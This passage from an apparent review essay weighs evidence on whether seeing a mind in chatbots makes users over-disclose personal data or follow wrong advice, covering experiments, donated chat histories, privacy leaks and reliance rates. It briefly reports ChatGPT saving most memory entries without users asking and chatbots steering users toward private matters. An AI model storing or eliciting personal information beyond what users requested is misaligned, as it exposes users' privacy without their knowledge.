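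Viewers of the humanlike style rated the chatbot at about 4.6 out of 7 for how safe their information would be, against 3.6 for the mechanical style. A mediation analysis attributed part of the effect on willingness to this difference. That evidence is weaker than the effect of style on perceived security, because style was randomly assigned and perceived security was not. The friendly wording made viewers feel safer even though it gave them no information about who could read the conversation. If that feeling is mistaken, it could lead to over-disclosure in the sense defined above.

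Stock and colleagues had a chatbot ask personal questions of 178 people, mostly young adults in the German-speaking countries and northern Italy. The chatbot had a stylised photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or no picture. The researchers counted the words in the written answers to four open questions and scored the answers for depth, using signs such as shame, sensitive details and admissions of failure.

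People who saw the woman's face wrote longer and more revealing answers when the chatbot asked what they were most scared of (*d* = roughly 0.4 to 0.6), although the researchers had expected the face to discourage disclosure. The other three questions, which covered what people disliked about their looks, why they loved someone and what they did with friends or family, showed no difference. A difference on one question out of four is weak support for a general conclusion. Ten people with the robot skipped or dodged a question, compared with six with each of the other two, which is too small a difference to mean much.

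One further result may favour the machine hypothesis. Participants who saw the woman's face claimed to have offered their seat to strangers more often than those who saw no picture. Stock and colleagues count this claim as disclosure, but it also flatters the person making it. The face may have made some people want to look good, as the thought of a human observer did in the SimSensei study.

The results of earlier experiments also conflict. Of the fourteen that Chen, Li and Ham list, Sah and Peng's is especially helpful because it varied pictures and language separately, though on a health website rather than a chatbot. Humanlike pictures made people more self-conscious and so less forthcoming, while humanlike language made them more forthcoming. Other results partly match. Pickard and Roster found people disclosed more to a faceless agent than to one with a humanlike face. Kang and Kang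 found less disclosure to a counselling chatbot that had a visual interface, especially when its personality was introverted, as *From robots to chatbots* also reports. Lee and Lee found no significant effect of a therapy chatbot's profile picture.

The findings don't fit a simple rule that faces make people feel watched and friendly words make them feel welcome. Cox and Ooi found that a formal style encouraged disclosure about sensitive health matters, and Wang and colleagues found that a highly humanlike recommendation system reduced disclosure. A student thesis, *User self-disclosure towards a sexual health chatbot*, found either no effect or inconclusive evidence for humanlike cues. Liu and colleagues found that changing the chatbot's name made no significant difference. People were more willing to disclose when the conversation had a practical purpose, as Amina's did.

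Researchers have begun to pool studies like these. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* covers 21 quantitative studies, and *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025) covers text chatbots more broadly. Pooling helps when studies estimate the same effect with different amounts of error, but here an average could hide opposite effects for different cues and subjects.

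Chatbots that talk about their own feelings offer a closer test of the prediction, because expressions of emotion were among the features associated with higher ratings of consciousness in Kang and colleagues' study of Claude. Lee and others found that people disclosed more to such a chatbot. But a chatbot that describes its worries also shows users what kind of answer to give, and people often return a confidence out of politeness. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes the findings on these chatbots as mixed and reports at least one case in which deep mutual disclosure did not create intimacy.

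### Strangers first, friends later

The two hypotheses may apply at different stages of acquaintance. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), each participant talked to one of two chatbots on two days. One chatbot presented itself as a companion that remembered earlier conversations, and the other as a stranger each time.

When the first conversation was about emotions, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger. They described the stranger as anonymous and less judgemental, while the companion sometimes seemed intrusive. When the first conversation covered only facts, that difference disappeared, and people enjoyed the companion more. A harmless first chat may have given them time to get used to the companion.

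This result needs cautious interpretation because the study measured comfort rather than the amount disclosed, and participants may have seen as much mind in one chatbot as in the other. The chatbots differed in whether they would remember what people told them. People confide in strangers on trains for much the same reason, even though they know those strangers have minds. Fear of judgement seems to depend on what the listener could do with the information later, as well as on whether the listener can think or feel.

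### Empathy without belief in feelings

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American chatbot users for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, asking what empathy from a chatbot meant to them and what they did in response. The interviewees divided empathy into five parts: understanding someone, feeling what they feel, caring about them, expressing support and helping. Most thought that chatbots don't feel what a person feels or care about them. Almost all (in this paper, at least three-quarters) regarded the chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation.

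Yet almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One talked to a chatbot about her father's death and took its references to their earlier conversations as a sign that it understood her. Another said he was more willing to talk about his past because a chatbot had identified reasons for his feelings that he hadn't mentioned.

On the two dimensions of mind attribution, these people ascribed a kind of intelligence to the chatbot but no experience. Cao and colleagues conclude that empathy can endanger privacy without making AI seem human. Feeling understood may be enough to make people confide, contrary to the friend hypothesis, which tends to assume that they must first feel cared for.

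Both hypotheses also appear in the interviews. One man said he could share more with ChatGPT because it had no genuine empathy, so he wouldn't feel embarrassed. A woman said she would be less open with a chatbot about her trauma if it seemed too fake or robotic. If an experiment averaged these two people's responses, the effects of perceived mind would cancel out, even though it mattered to both of them.

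Misplaced sympathy from a chatbot could make people disclose less. A few interviewees felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and responded to a user's irritation instead of fixing the problem, and one said this made her less open.

A few interviewees assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would take more care to protect their information, and one said he would share more personal details with such a chatbot for that reason. This resembles the result on perceived security in Chen, Li and Ham's experiment. About half of the interviewees wanted to know who could access their conversations, and most took no steps to protect themselves. A few avoided voice chat because speaking made it too easy to reveal something by accident.

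Cao and colleagues chose people who had already felt empathy from a chatbot, so "almost all" doesn't describe chatbot users in general. The interviewees also had to judge for themselves whether empathy had made them say more, which is difficult without having had the same conversation with a colder chatbot. The interviews are therefore more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them.

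### Do people regret what they shared?

*Tailored to you*, a trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), is the best attempt to measure whether people share too much. The trial tested what happens when a chatbot adapts to what it knows about its user, and the researchers announced their main measures in advance. The team, at Google DeepMind, included Weidinger, who led the 2021 paper that made the prediction.

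Participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The assigned topics were personal, such as a time someone had hurt them and a difficult conversation they needed to have. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory version received summaries of the earlier conversations. The survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, values, health, work and recent life events. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first day, 992 completed all five and passed at least one attention check.

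Participants with the memory and survey versions rated the chatbot as considerably more personalised than the control group did (*d* = 0.67 and 0.79). The trial didn't measure mind attribution, which is different from personalisation, but there is some reason to connect the two. According to Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, a chatbot with access to past conversations seemed more like a friend and also raised ratings of AI consciousness in an earlier trial, *Neural steering vectors*.

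The trial measured disclosure in three ways. Each day, participants rated how intimate or deep the conversation had been. After the last day, they reported how much they had talked about topics like their deepest feelings and things they felt guilty about. Neither of these ratings differed significantly between the versions. As a third measure, Gemini counted the separate feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in participants' messages.

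These counts rose over the five days in every group, but faster in the memory group, which averaged 3.34 against the control group's 3.04, about 10% more. The difference in averages fell just short of significance after correction (*p* = 0.052), while the faster rise was significant (*p* = 0.011) in an exploratory analysis. So people may disclose more to a chatbot that remembers them without noticing. But the count doesn't measure sensitivity, since a preference for red wine over white counts the same as a confession of despair. Memory increased disclosures of opinions and personal experiences more than disclosures of plain facts.

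The researchers measured regret by asking participants how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that sharing information about themselves had been the right decision, that they regretted it, and that they would do it again. Regret was 0.08 points higher in the memory group than in the control group and 0.14 points higher in the survey group (*d* = 0.08 and 0.13), but neither difference was significant. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors, are about −0.08 to 0.24 and −0.04 to 0.32, so personalisation is unlikely to have raised average regret by more than a third of a point. The researchers suggest in one caption that the survey version "may increase information-sharing regret", which is more than the test supports.

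This is a fairly precise null result about personalisation. It is less informative about over-disclosure, because the paper reports only how the groups differed, not the absolute level of regret. If a quarter of the participants in every group had felt regret, the comparison would look the same.

The timing also matters, because participants answered before the researchers told them which version they had used and how it had handled their information. Afterwards, they could ask to have their data permanently removed, and the paper reports one such removal. Removal requests are a better test than a questionnaire because they show what people do once they know more. But the researchers had also promised to anonymise the data and delete it after the analysis, so participants had little reason to worry, whereas users of a commercial chatbot may have more.

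Other results suggest that repeated use matters more than personalisation. Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and personalisation made no significant difference to how close they felt. By the end, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. They also found it more acceptable than they had at the start for people to share intimate information with AI, and this shift was larger than the shifts for seeking advice, care or friendship from it. No group went without a chatbot for the five days, so we can't be sure that using one caused these changes. Still, people could plausibly disclose more because they get used to confiding, without changing what they believe about the chatbot's mind.

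Personalisation also didn't make people noticeably more gullible or uneasy. In a final task, participants listed uses for a paperclip with the help of an AI. Half of its suggestions were impossible, and the personalised groups accepted no more of these than the control group did. They didn't find the chatbot significantly creepier either. On the first day, they were less inclined than the control group to act on its advice. The memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on at that point, so the researchers suspect this was due to the different instructions given to the personalised chatbots.

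### From more disclosure to too much

It remains unproven that seeing a mind in a chatbot changes how much people disclose, and even the direction of any effect is uncertain. None of these experiments varied people's beliefs about a chatbot's mind, kept its replies the same and measured how much people disclosed. The SimSensei study came closest, but it varied beliefs about a human observer. *Neural steering vectors* found a 2.5-point rise in comfort with disclosure when chatbots were designed to seek a relationship. However, it varied the chatbots' design, not beliefs about their minds, and measured an attitude, not actual disclosure. People may disclose more when they feel understood and less when they feel judged. That would fit the mixed results, but it is my guess rather than a finding.

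The claim that the extra disclosure is harmful has even less direct support. The one trial that asked about regret found no significant increase, and its participants had unusually strong promises about their data. There is better evidence that people judge how private a conversation is by the chatbot's manner, which could lead to harm. Friendly wording made viewers feel that their information was safer, and a few of Cao and colleagues' interviewees expected an empathetic chatbot to protect them better. Peter, by contrast, infers that no one is listening because the chatbot has no mind, and he can end up equally exposed.

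To test for over-disclosure directly, researchers could let people have an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, then tell them who could read it and how long the company would keep it, and let them delete whatever they liked. The share of personal details people deleted would estimate how much they had over-disclosed by their own standard. Researchers could also vary what people believed about the chatbot's mind before the conversation and see whether that changed the share.

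Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues recommend a similar feature for everyday use, so that people can easily find and remove what they have shared. Cao and colleagues' interviewees asked for automatic deletion and for independent checks that companies delete what they promise to. These measures would help both Peter and someone who confides in a chatbot as a friend.

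## What people reveal in real conversations

In most experiments on disclosure, researchers chose the chatbot and the topic, but usage records show what people type for their own reasons. If seeing a mind in a chatbot led people to disclose too much, personal information should be much more common in social and emotional conversations than when people use the chatbot as a tool, for instance to fix code or translate a letter. This is because people are most likely to treat a chatbot like a person in social and emotional conversations. They should also disclose more as they get to know it.

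Finding this pattern would be only weak evidence for the prediction, because emotional conversations are about personal matters anyway. A man who asks for advice on his divorce has to mention the divorce, whether he sees the chatbot as a friend or a search engine. Finding a lot of personal information in conversations where nobody is confiding would be more informative, since that would need another explanation.

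### Five thousand WildChat conversations

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study to measure personal information in real chatbot conversations. It used WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users got free access to the models in return for letting WildChat's creators collect and publish their chats. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one from each internet address, so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate.

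GPT-4 labelled the tasks in each conversation, such as translation, personal advice or story-writing. A commercial Microsoft tool searched for identifying details, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. GPT-4 then looked for eleven kinds of sensitive topic that such a tool can miss, including health, sex, job applications and mental health. To check GPT-4's work, the researchers read 20 conversations for each label and discarded labels that were right less than 70% of the time. Average accuracy was about 89% for tasks and 87% for the remaining topics. For each label, they checked only conversations that GPT-4 had given that label, so these figures don't show how many it missed.

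More than 70% of queries contained at least one detected identifying detail, and almost 15% touched on another sensitive topic. Identifying details appeared in 48% of translation queries and 16% of code-editing queries, which the researchers call unexpected contexts, though both figures are below the overall rate. People rarely translate a document or debug a program to confide in someone, so seeing a mind in the chatbot is unlikely to explain the details in those queries.

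Much of what the tool found wasn't self-disclosure. Most of the details were names of people and organisations, and a name in a query can belong to anyone. Someone who pastes in a tenancy agreement for translation, for example, shares two names and an address without confiding anything. One WildChat user supplied a student's marks for a letter of recommendation, another pasted a message about a price negotiation that named the other party, and a programmer left an email address in a code comment. Many users also asked for stories, often erotic ones, and the researchers note that it would be hard to tell whether the names in them were real. An erotic story can still embarrass the person who requested it, but people can request one without seeing a mind in the chatbot.

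The study is a poor test of whether people disclose more in sociable conversations, because the researchers discarded the "general chitchat" label as inaccurate, along with two other task labels. Their list of sensitive topics seems to run from most to least common, with emotions and mental health second from last. If so, that topic came up in between 0.7% of conversations (the figure for politics and religion) and 4.1% (the figure for healthcare).

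WildChat's users are also unusual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that they had to consent twice to the collection and release of their chats, although some may not have read the agreement. Those who did may have held back. Others may have come because they had something to hide, since WildChat required no account. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that some people used it to request erotic stories or other forbidden content without risking a ban from OpenAI. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation, so the data cannot show whether people disclose more as they get to know a chatbot.

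### Donated ChatGPT histories

Donated histories avoid some of these problems. Each covers months or years of one person's use, and people wrote most of the messages before they knew researchers would read them. Karnam and colleagues collected histories from 300 people in the United States and four European countries, each with at least 100 conversations, dating from December 2022 to January 2026. They used GPT-4o to label each turn (a user's message and ChatGPT's reply) for personal data and for whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion.

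The results partly fit the prediction. Users revealed personal data in more than 35% of companion turns, compared with 18% to 20% of other turns. But only 14% of turns were companion turns. By a rough calculation, about three-quarters of the turns with personal data came from people using ChatGPT as an assistant or adviser. More than half of the conversations about mental health contained personal data, but so did more than half of those about job searches and drafting emails, where the task itself can require it, as writing a CV does.

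The companion figure is also partly circular, because Karnam and colleagues defined companion turns as social or empathetic ones. A user's description of a miserable evening might count as a companion turn because it discloses something personal. Role-play made up 43% of companion use, and some of its personal details may belong to invented characters. GPT-4o's labels matched the human annotators' on 79% of turns for personal data and 72% for the relationship.

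Users also revealed personal data more often when ChatGPT used humanlike language (26% of turns) than when it didn't (20%). The humanlike language may not have caused this difference. The user's message comes first in each turn, so if the researchers matched disclosure and humanlike language within turns, the disclosure came before the humanlike reply. One of their examples is an expression of sorrow at what the user is going through, which ChatGPT would be unlikely to write unless the user had just mentioned some trouble. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the subject of the conversation.

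The study measured users' own anthropomorphism by signs such as addressing ChatGPT as "you", saying "please", using slang and greeting it. "You" appeared in 72% of the messages that showed any such sign. Politeness is weak evidence that a user sees a mind in the chatbot, and English has few alternatives to "you", so we can learn almost nothing from these signs about what users believed.

ChatGPT's questions may influence disclosure more directly. About 60% of conversations in which users followed one of its suggestions or answered its questions contained personal data, compared with about 40% of those in which they declined. The share of conversations in which users went along at least once rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50% after it. These findings fit Weidinger and colleagues' suggestion that a chatbot can steer people towards private matters. But the 60% and 40% figures are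 hard to compare, because giving ChatGPT the information it asked for counted as following it, and that information was sometimes personal.

### Does disclosure grow over time?

The share of Karnam and colleagues' participants who revealed some personal data rose from 60–70% early in the records to over 90% after the release of GPT-4o, and the kinds of data became more varied. Over the same period, the share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language rose from about 30% to about 60%, while the signs of anthropomorphism in users' messages stayed roughly level. The researchers suggest that people may have come to trust ChatGPT more. But people also began using it for more subjects, with relatively more conversations about health and fewer about programming. Someone who uses a chatbot for more things has more occasions to mention something personal, even if each conversation is no more revealing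 than before.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides a better test, using 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who donated their complete histories in February 2026. An open-weights model, Llama 3.3, found personal information in 34.5% of the messages. The researchers measured each of these messages' position in its author's history by message count, so heavier use couldn't by itself produce an increase. On average, the first half of a person's history contained 52.2% of the messages with personal information. If people opened up as a bond grew, the second half should have contained more. There is no sign in these figures that people confide more as they get to know ChatGPT, though the information could have become more intimate without becoming more frequent.

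The subjects were mostly practical. Job and education accounted for 25% of the messages with personal information, and lifestyle and habits for 19%. Mental state, mental health, family and relationships, and sex and dating together accounted for another 19%. These categories describe the information rather than the conversation it appeared in, so some of the remarks about jobs may come from long talks about unhappiness at work. The 34.5% is also a loose estimate. The researchers say they filtered for direct statements about age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, yet age and gender together made up less than 2% of what the filter flagged.

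Comparing this figure, or the 22% of turns with personal data in Karnam and colleagues' records, with the 70% in WildChat can't show whether people disclosed more or less in 2026 than in 2023, because the studies used different definitions, detectors and users. The WildChat figure includes any name or organisation in a query, even those of strangers and fictional characters. The newer figures are meant to cover what people reveal about their lives.

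### Illness, distress and the need for help

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) looked for health information in 179,057 conversations. These came from the same group of donors, so the study isn't independent evidence. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information, and 3.6% posed a high or extreme privacy risk, for instance because they linked an illness to a named hospital. The most common type of personal health information was a detail such as age, gender or occupation, which people gave to put a health question in context, as Amina did when she asked about the blood in her urine.

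The researchers attribute the volume of health disclosures to anthropomorphism, arguing that ChatGPT's warmth leads people to treat it as a doctor or confidant. But they measured neither warmth nor what users believed. A simpler explanation, which they also describe, is that many people in these four countries face high medical bills, crowded clinics and too few doctors. People who can't easily see a doctor have a reason to describe their symptoms to a free chatbot even if they see no mind in it.

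Distress is another plausible cause. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) covers 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who donated their ChatGPT histories and completed a questionnaire about depressive symptoms. Those with at least moderate symptoms had higher disclosure scores than the rest (*d* = 0.42) and sought support in 11.3% of the conversations scored for disclosure, compared with 5.3% for the rest. The differences were concentrated in conversations about health and mental health. The group with more severe symptoms also used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., when few friends or doctors are available.

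The disclosure scores came from GPT-4o mini, and the researchers didn't validate them. Still, the result raises the possibility that distress, like loneliness, leads people both to disclose more to a chatbot and to see a mind in it.

The largest gap in these records is that they don't show what users believed about the chatbot. Mireshghallah and colleagues say it is impossible to tell from WildChat whether people thought they were addressing the tool, the model, the company or the researchers. Sehgal and colleagues' method could fill this gap. They paired donated chat histories with a depression questionnaire, and researchers could add one about how much intelligence and experience users attribute to the chatbot, preferably before asking for the histories. None of these studies did so. They also covered general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025)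 graded messages to companion apps by how sensitive they were.

### What detectors miss

Automatic detectors can miss sensitive disclosures and flag harmless text. A tool that looks for names and numbers will miss a question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, although the question reveals a drug habit. It may also flag a harmless line of code. In Mireshghallah and colleagues' sample, one apparent passport number was real, but the Microsoft tool was wrong about every string it labelled as an international bank account number. Most of those strings were access tokens for software, which are also sensitive.

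People can also reveal things without stating them. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then asked Llama 3.3 to infer facts about the users from the rest. It correctly identified the country of 95% of the Indian users and 53% of the Pakistani ones. It recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, partly because it took technical questions as a sign of a male author. These inferences, right or wrong, don't depend on what users think of the chatbot, and are hard for users to foresee.

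### How private chats became public

Several recent exposures show how far the real audience for a conversation can differ from the one users expect.

In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines find ChatGPT conversations. To use it, people had to choose a chat to share and then tick a box (Malwarebytes, *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that month that, despite a disclaimer, Google had indexed more than 4,500 shared chats, some highly personal. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) gives a later count of almost 100,000. Conversations with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok also became searchable.

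In July 2026, shared Claude conversations appeared in Google results too, some reportedly with names, addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic said that it does not give search engines a list of shared chats and that nobody can find the links unless users share them. In each case, users had chosen to share the exposed chats by link. Many probably thought that only the recipient would see them, so their mistake was about how a website works, not about whether a chatbot has a mind.

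Chatbot sites can also expose conversations without any mistake by the user. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, created accounts on 42 chatbot sites in May 2026 and recorded what each site sent to outside tracking companies. Half of the sites passed on conversation titles, and nine passed on the exact words of users' messages. Chatbot sites usually generate a title that summarises the user's question and put it in the web page, where tracking scripts read it as they would the headline of a news article. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked conversation content, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address, so a tracker could link a private question to a particular person. The researchers accepted cookies whenever a site asked, as many people do, so stricter settings might have reduced the leaks.

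Carelessness and bankruptcy can also expose chats. In October 2026, the security outlet Cybernews found 17.6 million files from 302.ai, a service that gives access to many AI models. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* that the company had left a database unprotected on the internet. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) says that nobody had confirmed any malicious access. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, is for sale in bankruptcy, and adult users' chat histories will pass to the buyer if the court approves, according to Bradbury's *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (2026). Zaman and Garimella mention that courts can also order companies to keep conversations.

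Chatbots keep some information for longer than users may realise. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 entries that ChatGPT had saved to its memory of individual users, and 41% contained health information. Users had asked ChatGPT to save fewer than 5% of the entries. It saved the rest automatically, sometimes recording a passing symptom as a lasting fact about the person. OpenAI has since changed how the memory works.

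These exposures came from share links, tracking scripts, an open database, a sale and automatic storage. All of these can affect a chatbot with no name or personality, so none of these cases shows that humanlike design caused the exposure. Humanlike design could still have led people to disclose more private information, especially on Character.AI, where the characters are the product, but reports of leaks can't show whether it did.

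Some direct evidence suggests that a chatbot's manner misleads people about privacy. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Participants confused humanlike empathy with humanlike accountability. They also wrongly believed that HIPAA, the law that protects what they tell a therapist, covered their chats. They may have assumed this because they were using the chatbot in place of a therapist, rather than because of its manner. The researchers collected no chat logs, so they couldn't check whether participants who held these beliefs had told the chatbot more.

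## Over-reliance: following a chatbot when it is wrong

Over-reliance is easier to measure than over-disclosure, because the standard is whether the chatbot's answer was right, not what the user would endorse.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a chatbot will serve its user well, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Someone who says in a survey that they don't trust ChatGPT may still copy its answer into a report that is due in ten minutes. People can also trust a chatbot without relying on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred a language model's advice to another person's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave to charity.

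Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Distrusting everything a chatbot says therefore only replaces over-reliance with under-reliance.

Over-reliance is different from emotional dependence, since a student can copy a wrong date from ChatGPT without feeling anything for it. Loss of skill is also a separate problem, because people can get worse at a task even if the advice they follow is always right. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it.

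Questionnaires can blur these differences. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* describes surveys in which students with higher "reliance or dependence scores" had more academic stress and less confidence in their own ability. The surveys can't show which came first, and a high score doesn't show that a student followed wrong advice.

### Two rates instead of one

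To find out whether advice changed an answer, researchers need to know what the person would have said without it. A common method is to ask for a first answer, show the advice and let the person switch. If a question has only two possible answers and the person disagrees with the chatbot, exactly one of them is right. Two rates then describe what people do:

*Wrong-advice rate* = switches to a wrong answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the chatbot was wrong

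*Right-advice rate* = switches to a right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the chatbot was right

The wrong-advice rate measures over-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses equivalent measures but reports how often people reject wrong advice instead of how often they follow it. Many studies report only the switch fraction, the share of all disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, such a measure shows how much people rely on AI but not whether they should.

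In an invented example, Hannah and Omar each disagree with the same chatbot on 100 two-option questions. The chatbot is right on 80 of them and wrong on 20.

| | Hannah | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 78 of 80 (98%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All advice followed | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Final answers right | 96 | 68 |

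Both accept 80% of the advice. Hannah catches almost all of the chatbot's mistakes, while Omar follows right and wrong advice equally often, so he over-relies on the chatbot when it is wrong and under-relies on it when it is right. He would have got 80 answers right by accepting all of the advice.

Studies are even harder to interpret when participants don't give their own answer before seeing the chatbot's. Researchers can then report only how often the final answer matches the chatbot's, which includes people who would have given that answer anyway. Chen and colleagues measured reliance this way in their study of the invented system Theta. Participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers 80% of the time and its right answers 71% of the time. The wrong answers are unlikely to have been more persuasive. Chen and colleagues suggest that many participants already held the wrong belief.

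### Forty questions about populations

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) is the most direct test of whether people who see a mind in a chatbot are more likely to follow it. In July and August 2024, the researchers recruited 500 American adults, chosen to match the population in age and gender. They analysed data from 410 and excluded the rest, mostly for failing attention checks.

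Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, the screen showed "ChatGPT's choice" and asked whether they wanted to change theirs. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 100, how capable they thought ChatGPT was of conscious experience and of 20 other mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as planning, memory and knowing, and ten concerned experience, such as fear, hope and guilt. About half gave these ratings before the questions and half afterwards. The average rating was 59 for intelligence, 12 for experience and 22 for consciousness, and 43% gave consciousness the lowest possible score.

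People who thought ChatGPT more conscious did not take its advice more often. The correlation between consciousness ratings and switching was slightly negative (−0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to just below zero). Colombatto and colleagues had added participants after inspecting their first results, which makes ordinary significance tests less reliable, so they also calculated Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The data were roughly 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. The researchers couldn't determine whether the true correlation was zero or slightly negative.

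The two dimensions of mind attribution were related to switching in opposite directions. For each extra point of perceived intelligence, people switched 0.31 percentage points more often (0.15 to 0.46). Rating ChatGPT's intelligence one standard deviation (25 points) higher therefore predicted switching about 8 percentage points more often. That link is statistically clear but modest in size, because switching rates varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points within each half of the task.

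For each extra point of perceived experience, people switched 1.04 percentage points less often, but this estimate is much less certain (−2.04 to −0.04). In the statistical model, the link with experience could vary with perceived intelligence, so the figure probably describes people who see almost no intelligence in ChatGPT, and the link is likely to be weaker for a typical participant. When the researchers analysed individual decisions instead of each person's average, the links with intelligence and experience were about equally strong and still opposite in direction.

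People who more often used social AI apps such as Replika and Character.AI rated ChatGPT as more conscious but followed its advice less often. This result also fits the prediction poorly, because if treating a chatbot as a companion made people defer to AI in general, these users should have followed ChatGPT's advice more often. They may still defer to their companion chatbots.

### More trust without more switching

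At the end, participants who saw ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). The correlation with trust in its advice on the country questions was only 0.11, and the Bayesian analysis was inconclusive. Participants' behaviour showed no sign that people who attribute more consciousness to a chatbot rely on it more, although a researcher who had used only the general trust question would have concluded that they do.

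People who said they trusted the advice on the country questions did switch more (a correlation of 0.58), as did those who trusted ChatGPT in general (0.41). Consciousness ratings went with trust but not with switching, which can happen if people who see ChatGPT as conscious switch less than others who trust it equally. By a rough calculation from the three correlations, the correlation between consciousness ratings and switching among people with the same general trust is about −0.23.

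Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an AI with emotions as volatile or biased, and so be wary of its factual claims. Or the general question may have made people think of other things they might trust ChatGPT with, such as a secret or a request for comfort. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How often people followed wrong advice

The paper reports how often people switched, but not the wrong-advice and right-advice rates. They can be estimated from its group averages:

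- People's first answers were right 62.70% of the time.
- The advice was right 62.48% of the time.
- The advice conflicted with the first answer on 38.57% of questions.
- People switched on 58.30% of those.
- Their final answers were right 63.08% of the time.

Per 1,000 questions, the person's first answer and the advice disagree on 385.7. The first answer is right on 627.0 and the advice on 624.8. Questions on which both are right count equally towards the two totals, so the difference of 2.2 must come from the disagreements. The disagreements therefore split into about 194.0 questions on which the person is right and the advice wrong, and about 191.8 on which the reverse is true.

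People switch on 58.30% of the 385.7 disagreements, which makes 224.9 switches. Right answers rise from 627.0 to 630.8, so switches that correct a mistake must outnumber switches that cause one by 3.8. That gives 114.3 helpful switches and 110.5 harmful ones. The rates follow:

*Wrong-advice rate* = 110.5 ÷ 194.0 = 57%

*Right-advice rate* = 114.3 ÷ 191.8 = 60%

This is an approximation, because averages across people don't show how each person's switches relate to their disagreements. The gap between the rates is also uncertain, because the tiny gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. The gain's confidence interval, calculated from the reported test, is consistent with a gap of about −2 to 7 percentage points. People were at best slightly better than chance at telling when to switch.

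Participants followed wrong advice 57% of the time, but on average switching did no harm, because the advice was about as accurate as they were. Someone who never switched would have got 62.7% right, and someone who always switched would have got 62.5%. Participants could have reached about 82% by switching only when the advice was right.

Following the advice wasn't foolish either. A real chatbot would rarely be wrong about whether Colombia or Germany has more people, so anyone who thought the advice came from ChatGPT had a good reason to accept it. People also got no feedback on which answers were right, so they had little chance to discover how poor the advice was. They switched their answers in 57% of disagreements in the first half and 60% in the second.

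These rates also limit what we can conclude about harm from the correlations. Colombatto and colleagues related mind attribution to all switching, whether the advice was right or wrong. People followed right and wrong advice almost equally often, so those who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT probably followed more of both.

In another recent experiment with a similar task, people also failed to tell good advice from bad, but they switched answers far less often. Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, gave 462 working adults six questions about countries' populations, and the AI recommended whichever country the participant had not chosen. Participants who got a neutral chatbot rather than a warmer one followed wrong advice 24.2% of the time and right advice 26.3% of the time. They may have grown suspicious of an adviser that contradicted them every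 time. Because these rates differ so much from the 57% and 60% above, no single figure can describe how far people over-rely on chatbots.

### Does perceived intelligence cause reliance?

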